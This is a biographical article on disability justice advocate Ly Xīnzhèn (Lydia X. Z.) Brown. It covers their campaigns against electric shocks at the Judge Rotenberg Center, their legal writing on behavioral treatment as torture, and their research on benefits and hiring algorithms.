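# Ly Xīnzhèn M. Zhǎngsūn Brown (formerly Lydia X. Z. Brown): career in disability justice, law and technology policy

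## Education, early campaigns and legal training, 2010–2019

Ly Xīnzhèn M. Zhǎngsūn Brown (born 1993) is an American disability justice advocate, attorney, writer and teacher. They began their career with student campaigns against the mistreatment of disabled people by schools, police and institutions, and later turned to the software that agencies and employers use to make decisions about people. Brown published as Lydia X. Z. Brown until recently changing their name. Their website used the new name by September 2025. Most of their best-known work is older, as are most of the hearing records, profiles and news stories that document it, and these use Lydia X. Z. Brown or, in the earliest years, Lydia Brown.

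### Ableism, disability rights and disability justice

Ableism is the prejudice and structural disadvantage faced by people who are disabled or perceived as disabled. In Pacific Standard magazine's April 2015 series *The 30 Top Thinkers Under 30*, Brown said that many people acknowledge racism or sexism, but few, even in progressive movements, know that ableism exists. Their examples were involuntary sterilization, wages of a few cents an hour, indefinite confinement without due process, and electric shocks in the name of treatment.

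The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 is the main American law against disability discrimination, covering employment, public services and other areas. The disability rights movement seeks equal treatment for disabled people through such laws. The disability justice movement sees ableism as closely tied to racism, poverty and other forms of oppression, and seeks remedies beyond legal rights.

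If a disabled woman lives in a state-funded institution but could live at home with some help, a disability rights lawyer has a strong legal basis for seeking services for her at home. The ADA's community integration mandate, which the Supreme Court affirmed in *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), prohibits isolating disabled people in institutions without justification. A disability justice advocate would probably support the claim, but would also ask whether she can pay rent once she is out, whether the police will come if she is Black and has a crisis in the street, and what happens to the people in the same building who never find a lawyer.

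The legal right also depends on a government willing to enforce it. Mehta (2026) reported in October, in *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities*, that federal policy on this point had reversed. Disability rights advocates responded by backing new legislation and working with the states.

Throughout their career, Brown has used the tools of disability rights, including bills, testimony and a law degree, for reasons that come from disability justice. They told Pacific Standard that leadership roles are open to someone who is disabled and gay, or disabled and poor, but seldom to a disabled person who is marginalized in more than one other way, although most disabled people "live at those intersections."

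### From a high school bill to Georgetown

By their own account, Brown became an activist by accident. They raised over $1,200 for a nonprofit's autism-awareness campaign, found that the organization's behavior contradicted its stated mission, and refunded the donors. Brown, who is autistic, then sought out the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an organization run by autistic people, and later worked for it.

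Brown began their first legislative campaign in 2010, while in 11th grade in Massachusetts. Working with Katherine Clark, then a state legislator and later a member of Congress, they drafted a bill that would have required police and corrections officers to learn how to deal with people who have autism or other developmental disabilities. By April 2015, according to Pacific Standard, the bill was in its third version and due for refiling. Brown was still lobbying for it in early 2016. They also served on a subcommittee of the state's special commission on autism.

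A petition brought Brown national attention. In December 2011, they saw local news coverage of Christopher Baker, a nine-year-old autistic pupil in Mercer County, Kentucky. School staff had punished him by putting him inside a large bag. Pacific Standard reported that this happened more than once, that the teacher left the closed bag in a hallway, and that the school described the practice as therapy. Brown's petition called on the school district to change its policies, and over 200,000 people signed it. The magazine dates the petition to 2012, but press coverage of the incident had begun by December 2011.

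Brown studied Arabic at Georgetown University in Washington from 2011 to 2015. They became the student association's first undersecretary for disability affairs, surveyed candidates for student government on disability issues, and wrote a guide to resources for disabled students across the city. In the fall of 2012 they wrote a proposal for a disability cultural center and assembled a planning committee of more than 20 people. The center would give disabled students a campus space and staff, as universities already did for other minorities. In 2014 an online campaign, #BeingDisabledAtGeorgetown, publicly collected students' experiences.

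As of May 2022, almost ten years after the proposal, Georgetown had not established the center, but it had made several related changes. It created a fund for sign-language interpretation and real-time captioning, and a post for an access coordinator. A cluster of disability studies courses followed in the fall of 2015, and in 2017 the university approved a minor in the subject, in which Brown later taught. Faculty members had also worked on the minor, so the student campaign deserves only part of the credit for it.

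### Law school, the Massachusetts council and the Bazelon Center

Brown had never intended to be a lawyer, according to the Association of American Law Schools' *Northeastern Law Student Selected as NALP Pro Bono Publico Award Winner* (2018). Brown nevertheless attended Northeastern University School of Law in Boston on a public interest scholarship and helped found a Disability Justice Caucus there.

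Brown probably received their law degree in 2018, which would make a 2018–2019 fellowship their first job after law school. American University's faculty profile, *Lydia X. Z. Brown*, lists the degree without a year, but other evidence makes 2018 a fairly safe inference. AALS has a photograph of Brown accepting an award as a law student on March 19, 2018. A month later, News at Northeastern's *The Autistic, Non-Binary, Queer, Law Student Fighting for Disability Justice* (2018) described them as a third-year student, and an American law degree normally takes three years. A Northeastern booklet from January 2016 also includes Brown among scholarship holders in classes up to 2018. Some summaries make Brown a graduate student during the fellowship, which would push the degree to 2019 or later.

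Much of Brown's training involved people in custody or facing criminal charges. News at Northeastern listed a prisoners' rights clinic, a civil rights and restorative justice project, and an internship with the state's public defense agency. During the same years, Brown taught a Tufts University course on disability in public policy and social movements.

From 2015 to 2017, while still a student, Brown chaired the Massachusetts Developmental Disabilities Council, one of the federally funded bodies that advise each state on services for people with developmental disabilities. They were the youngest person in the country to chair such a council. According to Georgetown University's *Lydia Brown*, they also represented the disability organization TASH New England on a council overseeing health care for people who have both Medicaid and Medicare. Brown therefore had experience with how public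 benefits are administered before they began to study the software that allocates them.

Brown's 2018–2019 fellowship was at the Judge David L. Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law, a legal advocacy organization in Washington. Justice Catalyst sponsored the fellowship, and its profile, *Lydia X. Z. Brown*, gives the project's name as "Empowering Students with Disabilities at Multiple Margins in Advocacy Against Harmful Discipline." The "multiple margins" include race and poverty. The Georgetown profile lists restraint, seclusion and school pushout (discipline that drives pupils out of school) among Brown's subjects. Seven years earlier, before earning a law degree, Brown had petitioned over the same problem in Kentucky.

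### Electric shocks at the Judge Rotenberg Center

Brown's longest campaign concerns the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, a residential institution for children and adults with developmental disabilities or behavioral and emotional problems. It is the only facility in the United States known to use electric shocks to stop residents from injuring themselves or attacking others.

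The center builds its own device, the graduated electronic decelerator. According to Disability Scoop's *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices* (2021), electrodes on the skin deliver a painful shock that is supposed to condition the wearer to stop a particular behavior. A staff member triggers it by remote control. The center's founder, Matthew Israel, designed the device around 1990 because an earlier one, which gave a weak shock for a fifth of a second, did not control some residents. Israel's first model gave 30 milliamperes for two seconds, and the strongest gives 90 milliamperes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared the first model in 1994 but never cleared the stronger ones.

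The center says staff use the shocks in response to aggression and self-injury. Former residents have described shocks for swearing or failing to follow directions, which the center denies. New York State education officials reported in 2006 that staff shocked students for stopping work for more than ten seconds. In 2002, staff tied an autistic student, Andre McCollins, to a board and shocked him 31 times over seven hours, beginning when he did not take off his coat. Video of this became public through a court case ten years later.

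Brown co-organized a protest outside the FDA's Maryland campus in 2013. On April 18, 2014, they filed a written comment with the agency on behalf of TASH New England, arguing that it should ban the devices as ineffective and dangerous. Six days later they testified in person before the FDA's panel of outside advisers on neurological devices (hearing transcript, pp. 192–195). The panel recommended a ban that year, and the FDA proposed one in April 2016 (Mezher, 2016, *FDA Seeks Ban on Electric Stimulation Devices Used in Aversive Therapy*). The panel heard many other people, and nobody can trace its advice to one speaker. Brown's more distinctive contribution may be the public archive of documents about the center that they keep on their website.

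The D.C. Circuit's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021) summarizes the FDA's scientific case against the shock devices. The agency listed burns, tissue damage, depression, panic, worse self-injury and accidental shocks as harms. It accepted that a shock can interrupt a behavior immediately but found the evidence inconclusive on whether the effect lasts. It had reviewed both the center's own data and the medical literature. The FDA issued the ban in March 2020 on the ground that the devices posed an unreasonable and substantial risk that labeling could not correct, according to *FDA Bans Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020), a notice from the federal Administration for Community Living (ACL). Brown supported the ban and called for reparations to survivors. A ban does nothing for people who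 have already been shocked, and here the disability justice position goes further than the rights position.

#### The defense

The center and many of its residents' families defend the treatment as a last resort for people no one else could help. Some residents have blinded themselves or injured their brains by hitting themselves. Michele and Charles Winters told the Center for Public Integrity that a New York facility had barred their daughter and that they could not keep her safe at home. At Rotenberg she wore a padded helmet with a face mask because she banged her head and bit her hands until they bled. Staff eventually put her on the shock device.

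The center also points to its safeguards. Under Massachusetts rules, clinicians must certify that other treatments have failed or that nothing in the patient's condition rules out the shocks. Peer reviewers and a human rights committee must agree, and a state court must find the treatment appropriate. The center's attorney told Martin (2021, *Court decision allows Canton school to continue using electric shocks*) that some residents had gone from injuring themselves 400 times a month to a few times. The center's director, Glenda Crookes, has conceded that the shock is painful but called the results "miraculous," according to an unsigned 2026 report by Puresource News. She described a man who had spent seven years in restraints and was free of both restraints and medication within 30 days.

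These accounts make it hard to deny that some residents were in serious danger and that other institutions had given up on them, but they are much weaker evidence that the shocks work. They come from the center or from families who chose the treatment, and they describe the successes. A change within 30 days is also compatible with the FDA's finding, because the agency doubted the lasting effects. Shain Neumeier, an attorney who has represented former residents, told Martin that families often do not know how severe or frequent the shocks are. If so, family consent is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Aleyda Martinez, a former resident quoted by Puresource News, said that people on the device behave differently because they live in fear.

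#### The ruling of 2021 and its aftermath

The center and a group of parents and guardians sued, and on July 6, 2021, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the ban 2–1. The ruling depended on how two statutes fit together. One allows the FDA to ban a device that presents an unreasonable and substantial risk. The other bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's authority to prescribe any "legally marketed" device for any condition. The judges did not decide whether the shocks were safe or effective.

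The FDA had banned shock devices only for treating self-injury and aggression, leaving them legal for other purposes such as helping people quit smoking. The majority reasoned that because the devices were still legally marketed, the FDA could not tell practitioners which patients to use them on. The agency argued that a "device" in law means an instrument together with its intended use, so the smoker's device and the Rotenberg device were different devices. It also argued that the power to ban a device completely should include the power to ban it in part. The court rejected both arguments but accepted that the FDA could have banned the devices completely.

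Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. The FDA had found the risk acceptable for smokers, who control the shock themselves, but unacceptable for Rotenberg's residents, who do not. Srinivasan saw no reason Congress would want to make the agency either ban both uses or allow both. Letting the agency ban only one use is the more sensible policy, whether or not the majority read the statute correctly.

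Brown, by then policy director of the Autistic Women and Nonbinary Network, told Martin that the ruling allowed the "continued torture of largely Black and brown disabled people." The center answered that half of the residents receiving shocks were white. "Largely" is too strong if that figure is correct. Brown also called for a new ban on all devices used to inflict painful shocks "on others," wording that would exempt the smoker. Such a ban might well have failed too under the majority's reasoning, because it still distinguishes one use from another.

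Disability Scoop reported in December 2021 that the full appeals court had declined to rehear the case (*Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities*). Congress removed the legal obstacle at the end of 2022 with a spending bill that gave the FDA explicit power to ban a device for a particular use, and the agency proposed the ban again in March 2024. One of its arguments was that many of the patients have disabilities that make it hard for them to speak out about their treatment (Al-Faruque, *FDA tries again to ban electrical stimulation devices*, 2024).

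Since then the FDA has repeatedly missed its own deadlines, the first in October 2025. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported in May that a final rule was due that month, but none appeared, and in July the agency moved the date to November. By early December 2026 it had announced no decision, and no federal ban is in force. The center was shocking about 55 of its 300 residents at the time of the 2021 ruling and, according to Puresource News, 54 of 347 in mid-2026.

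## Writing, work with autistic organizations, and honors

Brown wrote about most of the issues they campaigned on, often during the campaign. Some of their essays began as documents for an organization. Brown also started some of their organizing after readers wrote in.

### Autistic Hoya and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network

Brown started the blog Autistic Hoya in 2011, the year they entered Georgetown. Some readers thought "Hoya" was Brown's name, but it means a Georgetown student, athlete or graduate, as Brown (2023) explained in *2023 Update*, where they also declared the blog inactive.

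An early post by Brown listed 15 things never to say to an autistic person, such as "Does that mean you're really good at math/computers/numbers?" In *Autistic Student Advocates for Herself, Other Autistics*, a Georgetown University profile from their first year, Brown said that people who heard about their advocacy asked whether they had an autistic relative. The question implied that an autistic person could not be doing the work.

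Brown also wrote a good deal about language. In 2013 they defended the word "disabled" against people who hear it as an insult. They argued that calling themself disabled names one important part of who they are and doesn't reduce them to it any more than naming their race or gender does. The passage later appeared in *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* (2024), a proposal to reform a field whose best-known method Brown had by then described as torture.

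Brown found the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) partly by reading blogs. In an early 2019 history of their joint campaigning, Neumeier and Brown recall that Brown discovered the neurodiversity movement through autistic writers who criticized the charity Autism Speaks. The movement regards autism as a difference between minds that deserves acceptance rather than a defect to remove. Brown joined ASAN's Boston chapter while in high school and was a project assistant for the organization by 2013.

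Autistic Hoya then helped others as those blogs had helped Brown. When an autistic activist in New Zealand commented that they could find no others nearby, Brown told them about an ASAN affiliate there. A blog page about the Judge Rotenberg Center also grew into Brown's public archive on the institution.

### Murder and the promise of the ADA

In August 2013, shortly after the ADA's 23rd anniversary, the White House published Brown's essay *Keeping the Promise of the ADA* on its blog. Brown credited activists and policymakers with great strides toward the law's goals, which include equal opportunity, full participation in society and independent living. They then discussed the killing of disabled people by those who are supposed to care for them, a subject the ADA hardly addresses.

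The essay names three autistic victims, Daniel Leubner, Angelica Auriemma and George Hodgins, and says disability was the motive in each case. Brown argues that justice is unequal because the press, the public and policymakers then sympathize with the killer. This sympathy suggests to others that a disabled life is worth less, and a person who can be killed for being disabled, with little consequence for the killer, does not have meaningful equal opportunity. Violence is therefore an obstacle to the ADA's goals even where nobody has violated the ADA. Brown placed their own campaigns in the same category, including the police training bill and the work against restraint in schools.

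Three cases cannot show how common any of this is, and the essay has no figures on sentencing. It calls for serious discussion and better policies but proposes no specific policy. Later research supports part of the essay. The Ruderman Family Foundation examined press coverage of 219 killings of disabled people by parents or other caregivers between 2011 and 2015, and found that reporters nearly always favored the perpetrator's perspective over the victim's. According to Above the Law's *The Court System's Unequal Justice For Victims With Disabilities*, the foundation's report also found that courts tend to be much more lenient in such cases. The evidence for the press finding is stronger, because establishing leniency would require comparing these sentences with those for similar killings of nondisabled people, and the foundation's sample contains only disabled victims.

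### Behavioral treatment and the torture convention

Brown's most developed legal argument is "Compliance is Unreasonable," a chapter in *Torture in Healthcare Settings* (2014), published by the Center for Human Rights & Humanitarian Law at American University's law school. The center had invited responses to a 2013 report by Juan Méndez, then the UN Special Rapporteur on Torture. Shain Neumeier had drafted a report on the abuse of young people in institutions for Méndez's consultation, and Brown wrote a follow-up for ASAN on the Rotenberg center, which became the chapter. The chapter opens with Christopher Baker, the boy who was put in a bag, whose case Brown had petitioned over as a first-year student.

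Brown writes about "compliance-based behavioral interventions," which include restraint, seclusion, and aversives (unpleasant stimuli, such as electric shocks, that staff use to discourage a behavior). More controversially, Brown also counts the form of applied behavior analysis that the psychologist Ivar Lovaas developed for autistic children. In Lovaas's method, a therapist repeats short exercises with the child, rewarding "correct" behavior and punishing "wrong" behavior.

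Brown argues that these practices share the aim of making a disabled child look nondisabled. In a 1987 study, Lovaas considered treatment successful when autistic children seemed indistinguishable from other children their age. Therapists who want that result try to stop a child from flapping their hands or closing their eyes in bright light, although neither harms anyone and both may help the child cope. Brown compares this with how teachers once suppressed sign language so that deaf pupils would communicate as if they could hear. Brown also points out that Lovaas worked on a project to make "feminine" boys behave in more masculine ways. The mental health professions now condemn treatment that aims to change a person's sexual orientation, but they still accept similar techniques for autistic children.

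The UN Convention Against Torture defines torture by several elements, and Brown tries to show that these practices meet each of them:

- **Severe pain or suffering, inflicted intentionally.** Brown cites post-traumatic stress, panic attacks and depression among survivors. They add the harm of teaching children that their natural ways of moving and communicating are wrong.
- **A prohibited purpose.** The convention lists punishment, coercion and discrimination, and Brown finds all three. For discrimination they use the definition in the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which covers any distinction based on disability that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing a person's rights.
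- **The involvement or acquiescence of a public official.** Public school teachers work for the state. States also license and fund treatment programs, and some require insurers to pay for behavior analysis.

Brown also points to the victim's powerlessness, which an earlier special rapporteur had treated as characteristic of torture. Disabled children rarely choose their treatment, and many remain under guardianship as adults.

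The argument is strongest for restraint and seclusion. Brown draws on a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, an investigative agency of Congress. In one case, school staff put a nine-year-old boy with a learning disability in a small "time-out" room 75 times in six months for behavior such as whistling and slouching. His hands blistered as he tried to get out. In another, a West Virginia jury awarded $460,000 to the family of a four-year-old whom staff had strapped into a chair. The jury blamed the school district for negligent training and supervision but rejected the claims of assault and false imprisonment. Brown takes the verdict to mean that restraint is legally wrong only when staff are badly trained in it.

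The case against Lovaas's method is much weaker. Brown concedes that no empirical study had shown a clear link between the method and later post-traumatic stress disorder. They rely on testimony, including a mother's account of a gentle four-year-old who became violent and fearful after a 25-minute session of restraint and yelling. Such accounts are disturbing, but they cannot show how often the method causes this kind of harm, and the convention counts treatment as torture only if it causes severe suffering.

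Intent is also a problem for Brown's argument. Brown says discrimination is enough to establish intent, but the disability convention covers discriminatory effects that nobody intended, while the torture convention requires that someone inflict the suffering intentionally. Méndez's report supports Brown on one point by rejecting medical necessity as an excuse for abuse, though someone still has to show that a given treatment is abusive.

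#### The defense of behavioral treatment

Defenders answer that disabled children have a right to treatment that works. Brown quotes *The Right to Effective Behavioral Treatment*, a 1988 article on that theme that Lovaas co-wrote. According to the article, practitioners assess the behavior and the risk it poses, then weigh the effectiveness, restrictiveness and side effects of the available treatments. Brown replies that this list omits the child's own preferences. Defenders can also point to their field's research record. Clinicians widely recommend behavior analysis as the best-supported treatment for autism, a fact Brown acknowledges and finds alarming.

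Some practitioners have since accepted part of the criticism. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* calls on the field to change how it treats disabled people's language and identity. Others have produced a checklist for reviewing treatment plans, based on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. These reformers keep the method but reconsider its goals. Brown's chapter leaves some room for this approach because it exempts techniques that help a child develop functional skills.

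The defense is persuasive when a child is learning to communicate or to stop injuring themself. It is much less persuasive when the goal is to increase eye contact or reduce hand-flapping, because the treatment then prevents no obvious harm that could justify the distress. Better goals also don't fully answer Brown's objection to compliance if adults still choose all of them.

Leone (2025) goes further than Brown did, arguing in *The Neurodiversity Critique of Applied Behavior Analysis Therapy for Autistic Children* that the treatment violates the torture, disability and children's rights conventions, and calling on the countries that signed them to abolish it. The United States has ratified only the torture convention, so such arguments are probably more useful in a public campaign than in an American court. Brown presented their own arguments mainly as a platform for advocacy.

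### Disabled activists as teachers of teachers

Brown's later academic work is often co-written. Brown and Neumeier wrote *Beyond Diversity and Inclusion* (2021), a commentary on a national survey of discrimination in the legal profession. Its vocabulary resembles the blog's. They use "transmisia," from the Greek for hatred, instead of "transphobia," on the grounds that the latter likens prejudice to an anxiety disability.

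Brown is the last of five authors on *Toward disability-centered, culturally sustaining pedagogies in teacher education* (Kulkarni, Miller and colleagues, 2023), which discusses the schools that Brown had criticized in 2014. The article begins with the separate systems in which American schools educate disabled and nondisabled students. It argues that teachers who train within these systems tend to accept the separation without noticing, which it calls "dysconscious ableism." Disabled students of color fare worst and face more seclusion, restraint and suspension. One example is Kaia Rolle, a Black six-year-old with sleep apnea whom police in Florida handcuffed after a tantrum at school.

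The authors think part of the problem is that future teachers learn about disability almost entirely from professionals and rarely from a disabled adult of color. They propose five principles for training teachers that combine parts of disability critical race theory, which studies racism and ableism together, and culturally sustaining pedagogy, which aims to preserve students' own languages and cultures. They also tried the idea in a series of online workshops taught by disabled activists. Brown and Holly Pearson taught the first, on disability history and ableism.

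The article offers a framework but does not test whether teachers who take the workshops later restrain or suspend fewer children. A companion article by Brown, Dickens and colleagues (2023), in *(Re)centering the Knowledge of Disabled Activists, Poverty Scholars, and Community Scholars*, is a dialogue among the project's activists and academics about who counts as an expert.

### All the Weight of Our Dreams

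The Autistic Women and Nonbinary Network published *All the Weight of Our Dreams: On Living Racialized Autism* in June 2017 under the name DragonBee Press. Brown was the lead editor, with E. Ashkenazy and Morénike Giwa Onaiwu. Autistic people of color produced all of the writing and art, and Romper's contributor biography, *Lydia X. Z. Brown*, calls it the first anthology of its kind.

The book was meant to fill a gap in the autistic movement as well as in publishing. Neumeier and Brown describe the movement as historically white. They criticize activists who opposed the Rotenberg center with little understanding of its racial makeup. In 2015–16, 81.5 percent of its school-age residents were Black or Latino. The anthology could not correct that by itself, but it made it harder to claim that there were no autistic writers of color to read or invite.

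### The Autistic Women and Nonbinary Network and the Autistic People of Color Fund

Brown served on the board of the Autistic Women and Nonbinary Network, which works on neurodiversity, gender and disability justice, and later became its director of policy, advocacy and external affairs. They held that job by July 2021, when they called for a new ban in response to the court ruling on the Rotenberg shock devices. For a time they also worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *Connecting Disability Work with Broader Diversity*. Their current Georgetown University faculty biography, *Ly Xīnzhèn Zhǎngsūn Brown*, lists the network among their former employers.

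Brown also founded the Autistic People of Color Fund. The Anti-Eugenics Project's *Lydia X. Z. Brown* gives its original name as the Fund for Community Reparations for Autistic People of Color's Interdependence, Survival, and Empowerment. Community members contribute the money, and the fund distributes it as mutual aid, meaning direct help between people who regard one another as equals. The word "reparations" presents the payments as owed rather than charitable, and Brown has also used it for what survivors of the Rotenberg shocks should receive. The fund offers peer support as well. Brown's biographies give no totals for money raised or paid out, so the fund's scale is hard to judge from them.

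### Honors

The White House named Brown a Champion of Change in 2013 for the ADA's anniversary. It cited their commitment to the law's promise and said they embodied the next generation of disability leaders. A year later, the Washington Peace Center gave them a youth activist award for their work with ASAN and the Washington Metro Disabled Students Collective, a group they had co-founded in college.

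In 2015 Pacific Standard named Brown one of its 30 top thinkers under 30 in the social sciences for defending marginalized people. In 2018 the National Association for Law Placement gave them its Pro Bono Publico Award, which goes each year to one American law student for unpaid legal service to underserved people.

All of these honors recognized work Brown did as a student. By 2020, they had a law degree and were working as an advocate. That year Gold House, an organization that promotes Asian and Pacific Islander leaders, added Brown to its A100, an annual list of influential Asian Americans.

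## Research on benefits and hiring algorithms, 2019–2021

After the Bazelon fellowship, Brown began working on algorithm-driven tools, software that scores, ranks or makes decisions about people using fixed rules or patterns learned from data. In October 2019, Georgetown Law's Institute for Tech Law & Policy hired them to co-lead its project on disability rights and algorithmic fairness. The institute's announcement, *Justice Catalyst Fellow Lydia X. Z. Brown Joins Institute Project* (2019), lists employment and public benefits among the project's subjects.

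A report on each subject came out in 2020, but by then Brown had moved to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). Alexandra Reeve Givens, the Georgetown institute's founding executive director, became CDT's president in May 2020. CDT started a disability program that year, according to its *Bridging the Divide* (2021), and the program also looked at subjects such as exam proctoring. Brown's starting date is unclear, but they were there by June. CDT's *July Newsletter* introduces them as policy counsel, and in it Brown recalls presenting their project the month before to the president of the Ford Foundation, which funded the work.

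The benefits report, published in October 2020, lists five authors: Brown, Michelle Richardson, Ridhi Shetty, Andrew Crawford and Timothy Hoagland. Four people at Georgetown assisted them. CDT published the hiring report that December under its own name alone. A student's review on a Syracuse University course blog, *Algorithm-Driven Hiring Tools* (2021), credits it to Brown, Shetty and Richardson. This is weak evidence, but the attribution is probably right, because the three had just worked together on the benefits report and Brown presented the hiring report's findings to a California regulator in April 2021.

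Both reports are about algorithmic discrimination, which is unjustified disadvantage to a group caused by the design, data or use of an algorithm-driven tool.

### Idaho's budget tool

Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for many disabled people to get help at home with eating, dressing and other daily tasks. The federal government lets states choose how to assess how much help each person needs. Some leave much of the decision to a nurse or social worker, and others use software. In *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, Brown, Richardson and colleagues studied about ten years of lawsuits over such software and interviewed lawyers and plaintiffs.

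Their most detailed example is Idaho, which adopted a new way of setting budgets in 2011:

1. The disabled person went to an assessment center, where an assessor filled in a copyrighted form that scored their need for help with feeding, toileting, dressing and so on.
2. The assessor copied the scores by hand into a digital budget tool.
3. The tool calculated a dollar amount, using a formula in an Excel spreadsheet that the state refused to share.
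4. Program managers could raise the amount only if the person needed more for "health and safety," a phrase the state had not defined.

People began calling the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho because the state had cut their benefits and they did not know why. One was Larkin Seiler, an engineering firm employee with cerebral palsy, whose annual budget fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. The tool may not explain the whole drop, since the 2007 figure predates it by four years. The resulting lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for more than 4,000 people with intellectual and developmental disabilities.

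In March 2016, federal judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the system was unconstitutional. The state had built the tool from only 733 of 3,512 participants' records, the ones it considered complete and reliable, and Winmill found this sample too small and unrepresentative. Assessors had to transfer data from about 17 pages onto worksheets, which created a "high likelihood of human error." Idaho knew it should recalibrate the tool every year as costs changed but did not, and it never checked whether the budgets met people's needs. According to the ruling, as quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights*, the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights."

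The judge also ordered Idaho to make sure everyone had a suitable representative before it confirmed a cut. People with developmental disabilities had been facing a complex appeal with no explanation of the decision, no written standards and often nobody to help them. According to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, the state agreed in a later settlement to write a proper "health and safety" standard, let people copy their complete assessment forms and explain budget changes more clearly.

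The case is good evidence that the tool was unreliable. It does not establish how many of the 4,000 budgets were too low, because the judge could find the process arbitrary without recalculating them.

### Arkansas and the four legal arguments

Bradley Ledgerwood, an alderman in Cash, Arkansas, has cerebral palsy and depends on his parents for daily care. The state used to pay for 56 hours of that care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. Then it adopted an algorithm, and his hours fell to 32 although his condition had not changed. The family reluctantly began to consider a nursing home.

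The report gives 43 percent as the average cut in home support in Arkansas. This figure needs some caution because the report's example, a fall from 8 hours a day to 5.5, is a cut of only 31 percent, while Ledgerwood's own cut was 43 percent.

Brown and their co-authors sort the legal challenges into four arguments. The oldest is due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a government must give people notice and a hearing before it ends their welfare benefits, and courts apply the same rule to reductions. A state can therefore lose if it fails to explain a cut, uses a tool so unreliable that the results are arbitrary, gives people no fair chance to appeal, or keeps the standards behind the decision secret. Courts disagree about how much a state has to reveal. Judges in Idaho and West Virginia accepted notices that did not mention the software, while a federal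 judge in Arkansas required the state to refer to the algorithm.

Ledgerwood and other plaintiffs won by arguing that Arkansas had not followed proper rulemaking procedure. State and federal laws require agencies to announce new rules and take public comments before adopting them, but Arkansas had proposed its rule without mentioning that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. The plaintiffs obtained an injunction, and four days later the state issued an emergency rule so that it could keep using the tool. A judge blocked that too and imposed sanctions for contempt. Five months later the state brought back an amended tool by the proper procedure, which removed the legal objection. Public pressure then led the legislature to make the agency abandon the system. As of October 2020 the replacement relied less on algorithms, though Brown and colleagues still considered it problematic.

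The argument against **trade secrecy** is that people can hardly contest a score if they can't see how the assessor reached it. Idaho resisted disclosing its assessment booklet because the publisher held the copyright and could lose money if people copied it. The state also worried, reasonably, that applicants would learn which answers would get them the most money. The judge ordered the state to show people the parts they needed, under a protective order that limited further disclosure. The report points out that such orders help only people who are already in litigation. Everyone else still has to accept or appeal a decision without the information.

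These three arguments are about procedure. They can defeat a badly built or badly announced tool, but a state can still make deep cuts if it explains its decisions, follows the rulemaking steps and uses decent data. The remaining argument, from the ADA's **community integration mandate**, is the only one that limits how much a state can cut.

### When a cut threatens life in the community

The mandate requires public bodies to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs. The plaintiffs in *Olmstead*, Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson, wanted to leave the locked psychiatric wards where Georgia kept them, and their doctors agreed that they could live in the community. Lower courts have since applied the Supreme Court's ruling to people who still live at home but face a serious risk of ending up in an institution, which makes the ruling useful for challenging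 a budget algorithm.

The report overstates *Olmstead* on one point. It attributes to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg the view that lack of funding cannot justify unnecessary segregation, but she was quoting the trial court. The Supreme Court let states consider their resources and the needs of other disabled people, so a state with a tight budget has more of a defense than the report suggests.

In October 2020, the month the report appeared, a federal appeals court decided *Waskul v. Washtenaw County Community Mental Health*, a Michigan case. In February 2021, Brown analyzed the case in *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People’s Constitutional Due Process Rights*, written for the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), a legal advocacy organization. The county used an algorithm to determine how many hours of care a person needed, then multiplied the hours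 by a fixed rate. Until 2015, the resulting sum paid only for care workers' time, and people billed the state separately for costs such as transportation and workers' compensation insurance. The county then made the same sum cover those costs too, without changing the algorithm.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the algorithm allots someone 40 hours of care a week at $15 an hour, or $600, and their transportation and insurance cost another $90. Under the old method, they receive $690 and can pay for all 40 hours. Under the new one, they are still allotted 40 hours but receive only $600, which leaves $510 for care after the other costs. They can buy 34 hours at the old wage, or offer $12.75 an hour for all 40, which workers may not accept.

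The real plaintiffs described similar problems. Cory Schneider had to rely on aging grandparents for 75 hours of care a week. Kevin Wiesner's guardian had to stay with him for at least 40 hours a week, could not take a job outside the home, and risked foreclosure. Brown's main lesson was that the county had presented a policy decision as a technical adjustment. The algorithm worked as its designers intended, so an audit of its accuracy might well have found nothing wrong.

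Brown called the decision one of the first in which a federal appeals court applied *Olmstead* to an algorithm-informed benefits tool. The decision's legal effect was narrower than some of Brown's wording suggests. The court found the plaintiffs' claims plausible and let the case continue, but it did not decide whether Michigan had broken the law.

A similar claim had failed in Florida. In *Brandy C. v. Palmer* (2018), the plaintiffs argued that the state's new allocation algorithm was likely to cut their services enough to put them at risk of institutionalization. The court ruled for the state agency without a trial because nobody had lost benefits or was likely to. The Waskul plaintiffs had already lost hours of care, and this difference explains the two results better than anything about the software does. It also means that disabled people may have to lose the help that keeps them at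 home before a court will consider whether the state may take it away.

Courts in Idaho and Oregon paused the integration claims while the parties worked on better tools. So by early 2021, none of these four cases had produced a final ruling that a budget algorithm violated the mandate.

### How hiring tools screen people out

CDT's *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020) covers software that searches résumés, analyzes faces and voices in recorded interviews, or scores applicants on simple video games and personality tests. According to the report, 76 percent of companies with more than 100 employees used personality tests, and about a third of businesses used some form of AI in hiring or other personnel work. *Statement of Lydia X. Z. Brown* (2021), Brown's testimony to California's Fair Employment and Housing Council, says that a third of businesses use "AI-powered hiring tools," a stronger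 claim than the report's figure supports.

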